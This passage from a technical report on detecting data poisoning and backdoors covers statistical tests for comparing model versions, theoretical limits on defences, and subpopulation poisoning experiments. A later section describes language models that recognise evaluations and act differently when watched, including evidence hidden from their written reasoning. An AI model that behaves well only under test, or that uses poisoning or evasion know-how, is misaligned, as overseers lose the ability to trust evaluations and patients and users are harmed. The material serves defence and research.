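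By the formula above, going from 1,000 to a million candidate regions increases the inputs needed per region by only about 70%, because the Bonferroni threshold rises slowly. The one-sided threshold is 3.9 standard errors for 1,000 regions, 4.4 for 10,000 and 5.3 for a million. It therefore seems better to search many candidates than to risk having none that fits the damage.

If a candidate region contains a share *c* of the damaged inputs, a share *q* of the region's inputs are damaged, and normal churn is similar everywhere, the signal is √(*c* × *q*) times what a perfectly drawn region would give. For example, a cluster that contains half of the affected children's X-rays, and in which half of the X-rays are theirs, gives half the signal. Testing a million well-chosen candidates can therefore easily be worthwhile, even though it requires a signal 1.4 standard errors larger.

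### The regression test of Kim, Lee and Lei

Local two-sample tests estimate at each point whether two sets of data differ there, so they don't need a list of regions. *Local Two-Sample Testing* (Freeman, Kim and Lee, 2017) describes an early method from cell biology that divided the space into boxes and compared the two sets in each box. This becomes impractical when each input has many measurements, since dividing each of 10 axes into 10 parts makes 10 billion boxes.

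Kim, Lee and Lei (2018), in *Global and Local Two-Sample Tests via Regression*, turn the problem into one of prediction. They pool the two samples and label each point 0 or 1 according to the sample it came from. If the samples come from the same distribution, a point's position gives no clue to its label. Let *m*(*x*) be the probability that a point at *x* has label 1, and *π* the overall share of points with label 1. The test looks for places where *m*(*x*) differs from *π*, as follows:

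1. Estimate *m*(*x*) with any regression method. The simplest is to take the share of 1s among the *k* points nearest to *x*.
2. At each location of interest, compute the statistic (*m*(*x*) − *π*)², using the estimates.
3. Shuffle the labels at random and recompute the statistics. Repeat this *B* times.
4. At each location, the p-value is (1 + the number of shuffles with a larger statistic)/(*B* + 1).
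5. Correct for the number of locations and report those that remain significant.

In one simulation, Kim and colleagues compared two distributions, each made of eight round clusters, with one distribution's clusters on the black squares of a four-by-four checkerboard and the other's on the white squares. They drew 2,000 points from each and tested for a difference at every location on a 50 × 50 grid, using a correction that limits the chance of any false alarm to 5%. The test found most of the places where the distributions differed. This was a fairly easy case, because almost all the points near the centre of a cluster came from one sample.

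The shuffling can require a lot of computation. With *B* shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(*B* + 1), so a Bonferroni correction for 2,500 locations needs about 50,000 shuffles before any location can be significant. Each shuffle is fast with nearest neighbours, because the neighbours stay the same and only their labels change, but other regression methods have to be refitted each time. Kim and colleagues also derive a large-sample approximation for nearest neighbours and similar methods that avoids the shuffling.

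The choice of regression method affects which differences the test can find. In one simulation, each sample had 20 points with 20 measurements per point, and the two distributions differed only in the spread of one measurement. A test using random forests (averages of many decision trees) detected the difference 63% of the time, while one using the maximum mean discrepancy detected it 4% of the time, no better than chance. When all of 200 measurements shifted slightly, the maximum mean discrepancy did better, detecting the difference 94% of the time compared with 63% for random forests. These simulations tested only whether the distributions differed, not where, but they suggest that trees are the better choice if the damage probably depends on one or two attributes, such as age.

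### From comparing datasets to comparing versions

Statisticians built these local tests to compare datasets. For example, Kim and colleagues applied theirs to galaxies, and Landa and colleagues to arsenic in wells and cells from melanoma patients. Neither team compared model versions. If a hospital runs both versions on the same X-rays, the two sets of inputs are identical, so a test on the inputs alone would find no difference. Adding each version's output to its copy of the inputs doesn't fully solve the problem, because every X-ray appears twice and the test assumes independent points.

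A more natural adaptation sets the label *z* to 1 if the versions disagree on an input and 0 if they agree, instead of using it to record which sample the input came from. The regression then estimates *r*(*x*), the probability of disagreement on inputs like *x*. If the outputs are probability distributions, *z* can be the total variation distance between them, and *r*(*x*) is the average distance for inputs near *x*.

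Shuffling these labels tests whether disagreement is equally likely everywhere. Clean versions disagree more often on borderline cases, so in a hospital this test would flag regions of difficult X-rays even after clean updates. Staff need to compare *r*(*x*) with *r*₀(*x*), the chance of disagreement between earlier clean versions, and set their alarm threshold from the variation among those versions.

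Suppose the hospital looks at the 100 nearest neighbours of a child's X-ray, and all of them are also children's X-rays. The model's answer has changed on about 50 of them, compared with 5.45% of the whole monitoring set. If the overall rate is taken as normal for this group, the excess is about 20 standard errors, which roughly agrees with the direct comparison of children. The method uses only the similarity between X-rays, so no one has to identify age as relevant beforehand.

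### The random-walk test on graphs

The regression test is better at detecting a difference than at locating it exactly. Its guarantee against false alarms assumes that the two distributions are the same everywhere. Kim and colleagues note that they cannot guarantee the error rate at each remaining location once the distributions differ somewhere. Landa and colleagues add that the estimate at a point depends on labels from a surrounding neighbourhood, whose extent can be hard to determine.

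Their own test defines neighbourhoods explicitly, using a graph that links each input to others like it. A walker starts at one input and repeatedly moves to a linked one at random. After a few steps the walker is probably still close by, and after many steps it could be almost anywhere in that connected part of the graph. The probabilities of being at each input after *t* steps are the weights that define a neighbourhood, so increasing *t* enlarges it. Because the walker only follows links, the neighbourhood can take any shape that the data have. In an example with 2,400 points on a rolled-up sheet, the test followed the sheet instead of jumping between layers.

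For a neighbourhood with weights *w*, the statistic is the weighted average of *z* − *p*, divided by the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Here *p* is the expected share of 1s. When *m* inputs have equal weight, this simplifies to

√*m* × (local share of 1s − *p*)

The method flags a neighbourhood only if the statistic exceeds √(½ ln(*M*/*α*)), where *M* is the number of neighbourhoods and *α* is the permitted chance of a false alarm. With *α* at 5%, the threshold is 2.2 for 1,000 neighbourhoods and 3.4 for a billion. The method selects its own set of step counts, which keeps *M* to at most the order of *n*² log *n* for *n* inputs.

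If *z* is disagreement, the 100 children score √100 × (0.50 − 0.05) = 4.5 and pass the threshold. The threshold also remains valid if *p* varies from input to input, so staff who knew the normal churn for each kind of X-ray could use it. Like the standard errors above, the threshold requires disagreements on different inputs to be independent.

The test is very cautious when churn is low, because its threshold allows for labels as variable as coin tosses and disagreement at a rate of 5% varies much less. For 1,000 neighbourhoods, the 2.2 in the threshold amounts to about 10 standard errors of normal churn, while Bonferroni requires only 3.9 under the normal approximation. With an exact binomial threshold, the test would detect smaller damage.

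Landa and colleagues express the smallest detectable region as its number of inputs multiplied by the squared average difference. From their bounds, guaranteeing 80% power requires a product of about 12 to 31, depending on the graph and the sample size. If disagreement rises from 5% to 50%, the region must contain 60 to 155 inputs. The required product grows with the logarithm of the total number of inputs, and they prove that no single test can improve on that growth rate for all graphs.

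### Confirmation on fresh inputs

The region that scores highest in a search usually does so partly by chance. Suppose 1,000 clean regions contain 100 X-rays each and every region has a true churn of 5%. The largest number of disagreements in any region will typically be about 13. Someone who looked only at that region would conclude that churn had more than doubled, but 100 new X-rays from the same region would probably produce about five disagreements.

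The corrections above allow for this if staff fix the candidates before looking at the disagreements. Landa and colleagues formally assume that the neighbourhoods depend only on the inputs, not the labels. Without that rule, staff could always draw a boundary around exactly the inputs on which the versions disagree and report a region with 100% disagreement. A decision tree has a milder form of this problem because it chooses its splits based on disagreement.

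Fresh inputs solve the problem, and because there is now one region to test instead of thousands, the threshold falls back to 1.6 standard errors. If a search flags X-rays of children taken on a particular scanner, staff can pull another 100 such X-rays from the archive, leaving out any that either version was trained on. When there is no archive, they can search one half of the monitoring set and confirm on the other, though this weakens the search. Freeman and colleagues similarly fitted a random forest to 1,787 galaxies and tested for local differences at 700 others.

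Confirming a region on fresh inputs rules out luck in the choice of inputs, but it doesn't prove poisoning. If clean retraining always changes many answers for newborns, fresh X-rays of newborns will show the same difference. Only a comparison with clean updates can rule out this explanation.

### High dimension and poor representations

Every method that groups similar inputs gets worse as the number of dimensions grows, because even the nearest neighbours are far apart. Kim and colleagues show that, when the difference varies smoothly, the smallest detectable squared difference at a point shrinks in proportion to *n*^(−2/(2+*D*)), where *n* is the number of points and *D* the number of dimensions. Halving this squared difference takes 4 times as much data in two dimensions, 64 times as much in 10, and 67 million times as much in 50. They prove that no test can improve on this rate without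 further assumptions.

The relevant number of dimensions can be much lower than the number of measurements. Another simulation used 256-pixel images of a single straight edge, each completely described by two numbers, the edge's angle and position. With only 100 images per sample, the test found most of the local differences. Chest X-rays also vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels, though in more than two.

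Which inputs count as similar depends on the representation. A network trained to recognise pneumonia may group X-rays with similar shadows largely regardless of the patient's age, which would scatter the children's X-rays among the adults'. If only 20 of the 100 nearest neighbours of a child's X-ray are from children, about 14 of the 100 answers will have changed. The signal drops from about 20 standard errors to 3.8, just below the threshold for 1,000 regions, although the damage is the same.

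The new version's own representation is a poor choice because the poisoning may have altered it. The reference version's representation is safer if that version is clean, and a separate general-purpose image model's is safer still. Adding candidates has little downside, so staff could use several representations together with the recorded attributes and correct for the total number of candidates.

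### Automatic descriptions of differences between language models

When the versions being compared are language models, a list of flagged prompts is hard to interpret, and recent work uses other language models to describe what has changed. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) presents a method close to a regional search. The method groups prompts by topic, using clustering where no natural groups exist, and collects responses from both models. For each group, one language model reads pairs of responses, typically 20, and proposes a difference. A second language model scores how well each response to held-out prompts fits the description, without being told which model wrote it. The description is kept if the scores separate the two models after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction. Each description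 cost about $0.09 on average, or $90 for 1,000 regions.

The method recovered all 36 personalities that Pope and colleagues had planted in a model, but those were instructions that affected its answers on almost every topic. The method had more trouble with a narrower change, when they compared a Llama model with a copy that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. On 135 groups of prompts about personality and values, no description of a difference survived. On 50 groups of prompts that ask the model to complete factual passages, about 10 survived, mostly describing vaguer or less accurate completions. Whether the method found a difference depended on the choice of prompts, and Pope and colleagues warn that it may miss rare failures.

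*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) tested two methods using 1,000 prompts from real conversations. On a model fine-tuned to give risky financial advice, both methods found the harmful advice, though the difference appeared on only 17 of the 500 held-out prompts (3.4%). In all 17 cases, the description pointed to the right model. Seventeen differences in the same direction would slightly exceed the minimum of 15 for a search of 1,000 regions. Both methods failed on a second model, trained to assume that the user was female. Few of the prompts gave that model an opportunity to show this assumption, and even on those it rarely did.

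Someone with access to a model's probabilities may be able to get a hint about a region that the monitoring set doesn't contain. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) runs a fine-tuned model and its base model on the same ordinary web text, lists the tokens whose scores have risen most at each position, and counts which tokens appear most often in these lists. A model fine-tuned on false facts about baking gave higher scores to words like "cake", even in unrelated text. On models with many hidden biases, one pass found words related to about a third of them. This is a partial exception to the rule that monitoring has to reach the damaged region. However, the method reveals the subject of the training, not whether it did harm, so a thousand honest paediatric reports might leave the same kind of trace as a thousand poisoned ones. It also needs two models that divide text into the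 same tokens.

*BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) looks for finer distinctions by searching for small contexts in which one model predicts text better than another, such as the word "were" in "if you were". Because the search uses the performance figures to form its groups, its findings need to be confirmed on fresh text. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), some methods that compare models' internal workings can report a concept as new when fine-tuning has only changed how the model represents it, and such findings should count as hypotheses until validated.

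A sensible check is to run the whole procedure on models that shouldn't differ. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), which compares internal representations, did this with two identical copies of a Llama model and found no spurious differences. Identical copies are too easy a test for a hospital or developer that retrains regularly. Comparing two versions trained separately on clean data would show how many differences the method reports without an attack.

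## Theory: poisoning that output comparison cannot reveal

A regional search can fail even when staff do all the statistics correctly. If the hospital's monitoring set contains no children, or if last month's version was already poisoned, the two versions agree on that set and there is no difference to detect. Some of these failures are easy to fix, while others affect every method that uses only outputs.

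### Scattered or slight damage

Suppose an attack changes 1% of the classifier's answers, scattered evenly over all patients. Clean retraining changes about 500 of the 10,000 answers, with a standard deviation of about 22, so the attack's 100 extra changes amount to about 4.6 standard deviations. In a region of 100 X-rays, the same attack adds one change to the usual five, or about half a standard deviation. A hospital should therefore keep the overall test alongside the regional search, which would miss this attack on its own.

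Both tests miss an attack on 20 unrelated patients, because it adds less than one standard error to the overall count and no region contains more than a few of the altered answers.

Damage can also be confined to one region but slight. If staff search 1,000 regions and clean retraining changes 5% of answers, they need more than 13,000 monitored inputs from a single region to detect a rise of one percentage point in its error rate, according to the power formula of Kübler and colleagues. Few hospitals have that many X-rays from a rare group. A one-point rise does much less harm than a 50-point one, so this gap in detection is probably the easiest to tolerate.

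### Regions that the monitoring set never reaches

Two versions can agree on every monitored input and still differ on all the others. If a region contains a share *p* of patients, *n* randomly chosen patients all fall outside it with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The table gives this probability for three sizes of monitoring set.

| Region's share of patients | 1,000 X-rays | 10,000 X-rays | 100,000 X-rays | X-rays for a 95% chance of including the region |
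|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.004% | almost 0 | almost 0 | 300 |
| 0.1% | 37% | 0.005% | almost 0 | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% | 30,000 |
| 0.001% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 300,000 |

The last column is roughly 3/*p*, a convenient rule of thumb.

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) uses the same expression for two functions that differ on a share *d* of inputs. They agree on all of *m* random inputs with probability (1 − *d*)^*m*, or about e^(−*dm*). This also covers a poisoned version that still gets part of the region right. If the attack changes half of the answers in a region with 0.1% of patients, *d* is 0.05%, and there is a 61% chance that 1,000 random X-rays include none whose answers the attack changed.

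The hospital also has to sample the region many times. With 1,000 candidate regions, a one-sided McNemar test needs at least 15 changed answers from the same region. If the region contains 0.1% of patients, the hospital needs about 22,000 random X-rays for a 95% chance of drawing 15 from it, and even then the test can detect the attack only if all 15 answers changed.

The easiest remedy is to oversample rare groups, for example by drawing 100 X-rays from every age band, scanner and clinic. Clusters of similar images can stand in for groups that nobody has listed, but very small clusters again leave too few test images per group. When Jagielski and colleagues divided their data into 400 clusters, some didn't appear in the test set at all.

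The hospital could monitor more thoroughly by running both versions on every incoming X-ray, so that the monitoring set includes every patient whom the new version could harm. This doubles the computing, and cases from rare groups accumulate slowly. A hospital that takes 500 X-rays a day would see a patient from a group that makes up 0.01% of patients about once every 20 days, so collecting 15 cases would take ten months. Twenty such hospitals using the same two versions could pool their counts and collect 15 cases in about two weeks.

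Against a backdoor, more sampling from the archive barely helps, and live traffic contains the trigger only once the attacker starts to use it.

### A reference version with the same poison

A comparison measures only the damage added since the reference version, however large the monitoring set is. If the reference already has 45 points of target damage and the new version has 50, the comparison shows a rise of five points. An attacker who spreads the poison over many updates can keep each increase that small.

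Poison shared by both versions may still make them disagree slightly more often on children. If it makes the classifier unsure about children, each retraining could get different children wrong. In the extreme case, two versions that each misread an independent random 60% of the children would disagree on 48% of them. Real versions share most of their mistakes, so the actual figure would probably be much lower. The extra disagreement would also look the same every month, and staff could easily attribute it to children's X-rays being hard to read.

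An older reference version helps only if it predates the poison, and sometimes no version does. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues, 2025) describes how a training pipeline can start from a poisoned pretrained model, and cites work in which further training failed to remove the errors. If the hospital starts from the same downloaded model every month, even its first version may have the flaw.

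The best remedy is an independent reference, such as a classifier from another supplier, but its training data must be independent too. If two suppliers download the same poisoned public collection of X-rays, both get the same poison, even if they build very different networks.

Independent models disagree more often than successive versions of one model, so detecting poisoning by comparing them takes more inputs, but the increase is modest when the poisoning causes a large rise in error. If clean independent models disagree on 20% of answers instead of 5%, the power formula gives about 63 inputs from the region, instead of 50, to detect a 50-point rise in error among 1,000 regions. Detecting a 10-point rise takes about 670 inputs instead of 340.

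Differences between suppliers that have nothing to do with poisoning seem like a bigger problem. One supplier may have had more paediatric X-rays to train on. If the flaw has been there since the first version, the two models have always disagreed on children's X-rays, so the disagreement never appears as a change. Radiologists would have to read the disputed X-rays to find out which model is wrong.

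### An impossibility theorem for local learners

Perhaps the hospital could avoid the need for a reference by cleaning its training data or using a more robust training procedure. Jagielski and colleagues prove that, for one kind of learner, no such defence can work against every attack on a region. Their theorem makes four assumptions:

- The inputs fall into *k* separate groups, and the learner knows which group each input belongs to.
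- There are two possible labels, and the learner gives the same label to everything in a group.
- The learner is "locally dependent", which means that it chooses a group's label using only the training labels from that group.
- It chooses the label that fits most of them.

According to earlier work that Jagielski and colleagues cite, nearest-neighbour classifiers, mixture models (which treat the data as a blend of several simpler distributions) and some linear models behave this way. The same work suggests that neural networks do too, but the evidence for that is experimental.

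In the proof, the attacker takes the group with the fewest training examples and adds a copy of each with the opposite label. The group then contains equal numbers of both labels. The dataset would be the same if the added labels were correct and the original ones were the attack, so the learner cannot determine from the data which label to choose.

The theorem states that the learner keeps its original answer with probability below one half. Strictly speaking, a learner that guesses when there is a tie can be right half of the time, but one more false example would break the tie in the attacker's favour.

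The attack needs at most *n*/*k* poisoned examples, apart from the tie-breaker, because the smallest of *k* groups has at most *n*/*k* of the *n* training examples. It often needs far fewer. Jagielski and colleagues give an example with 1,000 training examples in five groups, for which the general bound is 200 poisoned examples. If the smallest group makes up 1% of the population, 20 are enough with probability above 99%.

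The theorem doesn't cover a defender who has a clean earlier version. The proof depends on two situations looking identical, one in which children's original labels are right and one in which they are wrong. The earlier version learned from the original labels alone, so its answers for children differ between the two situations, and the defender can use them to tell the situations apart. The assumptions that defeat the learner also make version comparison unusually easy. When poisoning changes a local learner's answers for one group, it changes every answer in that group and none elsewhere. If training involves no randomness, a monitoring set with one input from each group is enough to reveal the attack.

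The comparison still can't distinguish an attack from a correction of wrong labels. It also doesn't help detect poisoning that affects a group new to the hospital, because the earlier version never learned a reliable answer for that group.

Jagielski and colleagues limit the result to purely algorithmic defences, and they suggest that a diverse, carefully annotated validation set might get around it. Real models also don't fully fit the result's assumptions. In the group's experiments, accuracy never fell to zero in any region, even with two poisoned examples for every genuine one.

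### Control of the training data

Esfandiari and colleagues prove that anyone who poisons a dataset effectively also makes the attack detectable. Their result is compatible with the previous one, despite the apparent conflict, because it assumes that the data source was clean at some earlier time. A clean sample of data resolves the ambiguity in much the same way as a clean earlier model version.

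The Conformal Separability Test runs in polynomial time, so the computation grows at a manageable rate with the size of the dataset. In theory, the test is guaranteed only to do better than guessing, though this holds however much computing power the attacker has. In experiments on road signs and small photographs, its error rates were close to those of the best existing methods.

These were fixed collections of images, whereas the hospital's data change every month. The proof assumes that clean examples are exchangeable, meaning that their order makes no statistical difference. New scanners and new patients violate this assumption too, so it is unclear how well the test would separate poisoning from ordinary drift.

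A simpler form of data control works against the attack on children's X-rays. If the hospital keeps a protected copy of its old labels, it can compare the copy with the archive and list every altered label. This comparison doesn't use a model, so churn and coverage don't matter. It doesn't catch false labels on X-rays that are new this month, and it doesn't help against a poisoned pretrained model.

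### The backdoor game of Christiano and colleagues

Christiano and colleagues ask how well a defender can do without a clean reference model. In the game they define, each model is a function that labels inputs 0 or 1 and belongs to a known class. The attacker can change the function directly, so this attacker is stronger than one who can only poison training data.

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's strategy, chooses how the inputs are distributed and picks an original function *f*.
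2. Chance selects one input from that distribution as the trigger.
3. The attacker picks a backdoored function *f*\* that gives a different answer from *f* on the trigger, but differs from *f* on at most a share *ε* of inputs.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives *f* with an ordinary random input, or *f*\* with the trigger. The defender can examine the function in full and has to accept or reject the input.

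Detection therefore means flagging an individual input as it arrives, rather than judging a model in advance. Christiano and colleagues chose this definition because Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues had shown in 2022 that, under cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can plant a backdoor that changes the model's outputs only on inputs that no efficient search can find.

A defender who guesses wins half the time. A class of functions is "defendable" if the defender has a strategy that wins with probability close to one against every attacker.

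The trigger must be chosen at random. Otherwise the attacker could start with a function that already gives an unusual answer on the trigger and "backdoor" it by changing that answer to an ordinary one. The defender would then see the same thing in both cases and could do no better than guess.

In this game, a defender who had both functions could catch the trigger every time by running both on the incoming input and rejecting it if the answers differ. A hospital with a clean reference is in nearly the same position, but clean retraining changes 5% of answers, so this rule would also reject one ordinary X-ray in 20.

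Without a reference, the result depends on the VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension, which measures how flexible a class of functions is by the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. The VC dimension is 1 for rules that report pneumonia when a single measurement is above some cut-off, and it is 1,000 for lookup tables with 1,000 entries. If computing power is unlimited, the best defender's probability of losing is roughly proportional to the VC dimension times *ε*, up to one half.

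Lookup tables show why a flexible class is hard to defend. If the attacker changes one entry out of 1,000, *ε* is 0.001, and the defender cannot infer the original value of that entry from the other 999.

When VC × *ε* is small, the defender can use the suspect function to build substitutes for the missing reference:

1. Take a random sample of about 1/(5*ε*) inputs and record the suspect function's answers. The sample is small enough that it probably misses all the altered inputs.
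2. Use these answers to predict the label of the incoming input.
3. Repeat with fresh samples, and reject the input if most predictions differ from the suspect function's own answer.

With a VC dimension of 100 and an *ε* of 1 in 100,000, each sample has about 20,000 inputs, and the defender loses at most about 1.5% of the time. If the attack affects all children, who are 1% of patients, each sample can have only about 20 inputs, and the guarantee is worthless unless the VC dimension is far below 100. Large neural networks have VC dimensions in the millions or more, so this theorem does not protect them against damage to a whole region.

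Defence is harder when computing power is limited, because the prediction method in the proof takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues show that a fast defence exists for any class that is efficiently learnable, meaning that a fast algorithm can find a nearly correct function from examples. But they also prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that no fast defence exists for the class of all logical circuits of reasonable size.

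Decision trees have a defence that is even faster than learning. In a decision tree, an input passes through a series of yes-or-no questions to an end point called a leaf, which holds the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, a leaf that takes 20 questions to reach receives only about one input in a million. A backdoor that changes very few answers must be at a leaf this deep, which ordinary inputs rarely reach. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, at most about 0.1% of inputs get past 20 questions. The defender therefore only has to check how many questions each incoming input passes through.

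This defence examines how the function computed its output instead of comparing outputs. Christiano and colleagues call such defences "mechanistic" and consider them promising, but they have few examples. Hospital staff could not use this one on a neural network, which has no leaves whose depth they could check.

### Models that recognise tests

Christiano and colleagues study backdoors partly as an analogy for an AI system that cooperates only when it detects signs of training. Comparing versions of such a system is an extreme case of poor coverage. If every monitored prompt looks like a test, the monitoring set contains no prompts from the region that doesn't look like tests, and adding more prompts of the same kind won't help.

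The forum overview *where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that when the evaluation group Apollo Research tested early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, the model recognised tests so often that Apollo didn't expect to learn much about its alignment without substantial further experiments.

Smaller models show signs of the same ability. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones. Their ROC-AUC was above 0.7 on all six models studied (chance is 0.5).

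A model can recognise a test without behaving differently in it. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that a model that does change its behaviour might behave well because someone is watching, or badly because it has worked out that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which aspect of awareness the benchmark measures.

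In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) checked whether fine-tuning shifts a model's answers less on questions that look like tests. He fine-tuned small open models on medical advice, varied the share of it that was subtly harmful, and asked each version questions such as whether it would take more resources than its task needed. Two AI judges rated how much the questions looked like tests, and the average was 6 out of 7. Across the 30 questions about self-interest, answers to the most test-like questions shifted no less than answers to the others. This is mildly reassuring, but the models were small, and Kaplan couldn't rule out an effect.

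The same experiment shows that a model's settings can hide a change just as well. One of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason in writing before it answers. Kaplan compared a version trained on advice that was 75% harmful with one trained only on correct advice. With reasoning on, the harmful version's share of acceptable answers about self-interest was 1.2 percentage points lower, which is within the noise. With reasoning off, it was 30 points lower. About 256 tokens of reasoning were enough to hide most of the difference. A developer who compared the versions only with reasoning on would have approved a model that behaves much worse when a customer turns reasoning off to save money.

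Catching poisoning that appears only under certain settings requires comparing versions in every configuration that customers can use. If a model can recognize tests, more realistic tests can help, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has built a tool that simulates realistic deployment environments for this purpose. Real users' prompts are better still because they weren't written as tests. A developer can send each prompt to both versions and show the user only one answer. This works less well for agents that act over many steps. Only one version can send an email or change a file, so the developer has to simulate the consequences for the other version, which might detect the simulation.

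Developers can also look inside the model. The easiest way is to read its written reasoning, but this reveals test recognition only if the model writes it down. According to the same forum overview, researchers who examined the internal activity of Anthropic's Mythos model found that it recognised tests and adjusted its behaviour without any trace of this in its written reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make AI agents easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than they expected. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need access to models' internals for this reason.

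In Kaplan's experiment, internal readings detected the change that reasoning hid. When 75% of the training advice was harmful, the reading for power-seeking moved 71% of the way to its value in the version trained only on harmful advice. But the readings also respond to harmless training. Training on correct medical advice alone shifted the same reading by about twice as much as the harmful content then added, even though the correct advice did not make the model's behaviour worse. To separate the effects of harmful and harmless training, Kaplan needed a matching version trained on clean data, which a developer who suspects poisoning may not have.

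## Experiments: damaging one region while overall accuracy holds

Comparing versions region by region is only worth the effort if attackers can damage one region and leave the rest of the model working. Researchers have poisoned training data themselves and shown convincingly that this is possible for classifiers of images, text and tables. The evidence for language models is weaker, because many of the experiments used triggers or did not measure the effect on other topics.

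### Attacks on classifiers of images, text and tables

Jagielski and colleagues published the standard experiments on regional damage in 2020 and revised them in 2021. They split each dataset so that the attacker had examples like the victim's but never saw the victim's own. The attacker picked a region, gave examples from it a wrong label, and added them to the victim's training data. Most regions were clusters of similar inputs, usually 100 per dataset.

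The experiments covered four tasks. VGG-16, a large image network, sorted small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten classes and classified faces from the UTKFace dataset by gender. BERT, an early language model, classified film reviews as positive or negative. A very small network predicted from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The table shows the damage when the attacker added about one false example for every genuine one in the region.

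| Task | False examples added (approx.) | Rise in error, average of five worst regions | Rise in error, worst region | Rise in error outside the region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 180 | 62 points | 74 points | 1.3 points |
| Faces | 40 | 39 points | 50 points | 2.9 points |
| Film reviews | 135 | 13 points | 20 points | 0.5 points |
| Census records | 45 | 34 points | 38 points | 1.4 points |

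The attack on the worst photograph region used 126 false images in a training set of 25,000, and the attack on the worst face region used 29 in a training set of 7,000. In both cases the poison was about half a percent of the data or less. The film reviews were more resistant, but with two false reviews for every genuine one, error rose by 51 points in the worst region and by at most one point elsewhere.

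Overall accuracy fell by less than two points. The five worst photograph regions each made up about 0.7% of the data, so by the damage formula a 62-point rise in error in one of them lowers overall accuracy by about 0.4 points. The 1.3-point rise in error elsewhere lowers it by nearly 1.3 points. Three quarters of the loss therefore came from outside the targeted region. Some of that may be ordinary variation between training runs, since error outside the region fell by 0.3 points in a smaller version of the review model. A developer who tracked only overall accuracy would have seen the fall but not where it came from.

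These are the worst regions, picked after the attack, and their test samples were small. A region with 29 training faces should have about 25 test faces, so a 50-point rise in error means about 12 extra mistakes. Picking the worst region probably overstates the damage, just as picking the highest-scoring region in a search overstates its score. Averaged over the ten worst regions, the rise was smaller but still large for images, at 52 points for photographs and 33 for faces, and only 8 points for film reviews.

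### Defences that filter the training data

Jagielski and colleagues tried four defences, all from 2018 or 2019, that are meant to remove the poison before it does any harm.

Two of the defences work by retraining. TRIM trains a model, discards the examples that the model fits worst, and repeats. SEVER discards examples that have an unusually strong effect on the model's parameters. The researchers gave both defences the exact number of false examples to remove, which a real defender wouldn't know.

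With two false faces for every genuine one, and a smaller image model, the damage in four regions without a defence was 48, 31, 29 and 24 points. With TRIM it was −2, 6, 19 and 26 points, and with SEVER it was 17 or 18 in all four. Jagielski and colleagues emphasise how inconsistent these results are, and a defender couldn't rely on them. But on average TRIM cut the damage from 33 points to 12, and SEVER cut it to about 18, which is still useful. On film reviews, TRIM had almost no effect.

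A toy example shows how TRIM can backfire. One region had 20 genuine points and 30 false ones, so the model learned the false label there. The genuine points then fitted the model badly, and TRIM removed them. The impossibility theorem for local learners relies on the same ambiguity about which points are genuine.

The other two defences, activation clustering and spectral signatures, look for training examples with unusual internal representations. Their designers built them to find backdoors.

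| Defence and data | Share of false examples removed | Share of all training data removed | Damage before | Damage after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering, faces | 100% | 26% | 22 points | 19 points |
| Activation clustering, film reviews | 45% | 31% | 51 points | 48 points |
| Spectral signatures, faces | 45% | 15% | 22 points | 29 points |
| Spectral signatures, film reviews | 13% | 15% | 51 points | 52 points |

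On the film reviews, spectral signatures did no better than discarding 15% of the data at random, which would remove about 15% of the false examples. Activation clustering removed every false face, but the damage barely fell. It also discarded a quarter of the training set, and the model got worse everywhere, with error outside the region up by 3.8 points. A filter can therefore remove all the poison and still leave the developer with a bad model, though newer filters may do better.

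### Which regions are easiest to damage

In *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, Rose, Suya and Evans measured how many false examples it took to make a model misclassify half of a region. They attacked more than 12,000 regions in artificial data and 2,736 groups in census data. All their models were linear support vector machines, which separate two classes with a flat boundary.

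Almost every region was easy to damage if the clean model was inaccurate to begin with. When the clean model was accurate, the amount of poison needed varied widely by region, from about 5% to 36% of the training set in one artificial dataset. In the census data, two groups of women in clerical jobs were similar in size and differed only in family status, and the clean model classified both perfectly. Yet the attack needed poison equal to 7% of the training set for one group and only 2% for the other.

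A region was harder to damage when getting it wrong forced the model to fit other data less well. The region's size and the clean model's accuracy there did not predict the difficulty. To measure this tradeoff, the researchers looked for the model that best fit the clean data while getting at least half of the region wrong, and compared its fit with the clean model's. If the two fit almost equally well, the region is easy to attack.

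*Poisoning Attacks and Subpopulation Susceptibility* (2022), an earlier article by the same team, illustrates the geometry with two-dimensional animations. A region at the edge of a cluster is vulnerable because the decision boundary can move across it while affecting few other points. A region in the middle is harder to attack because the surrounding points hold the boundary in place, and one such region required more than 800 poisoned points.

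The regions that are easiest to attack are also the ones where an attack does the least damage elsewhere, which is a problem for anyone who relies on overall accuracy. Defenders can use the same measure. For example, a hospital could calculate it for its own patient groups and add more X-rays from the most exposed groups to the monitoring set.

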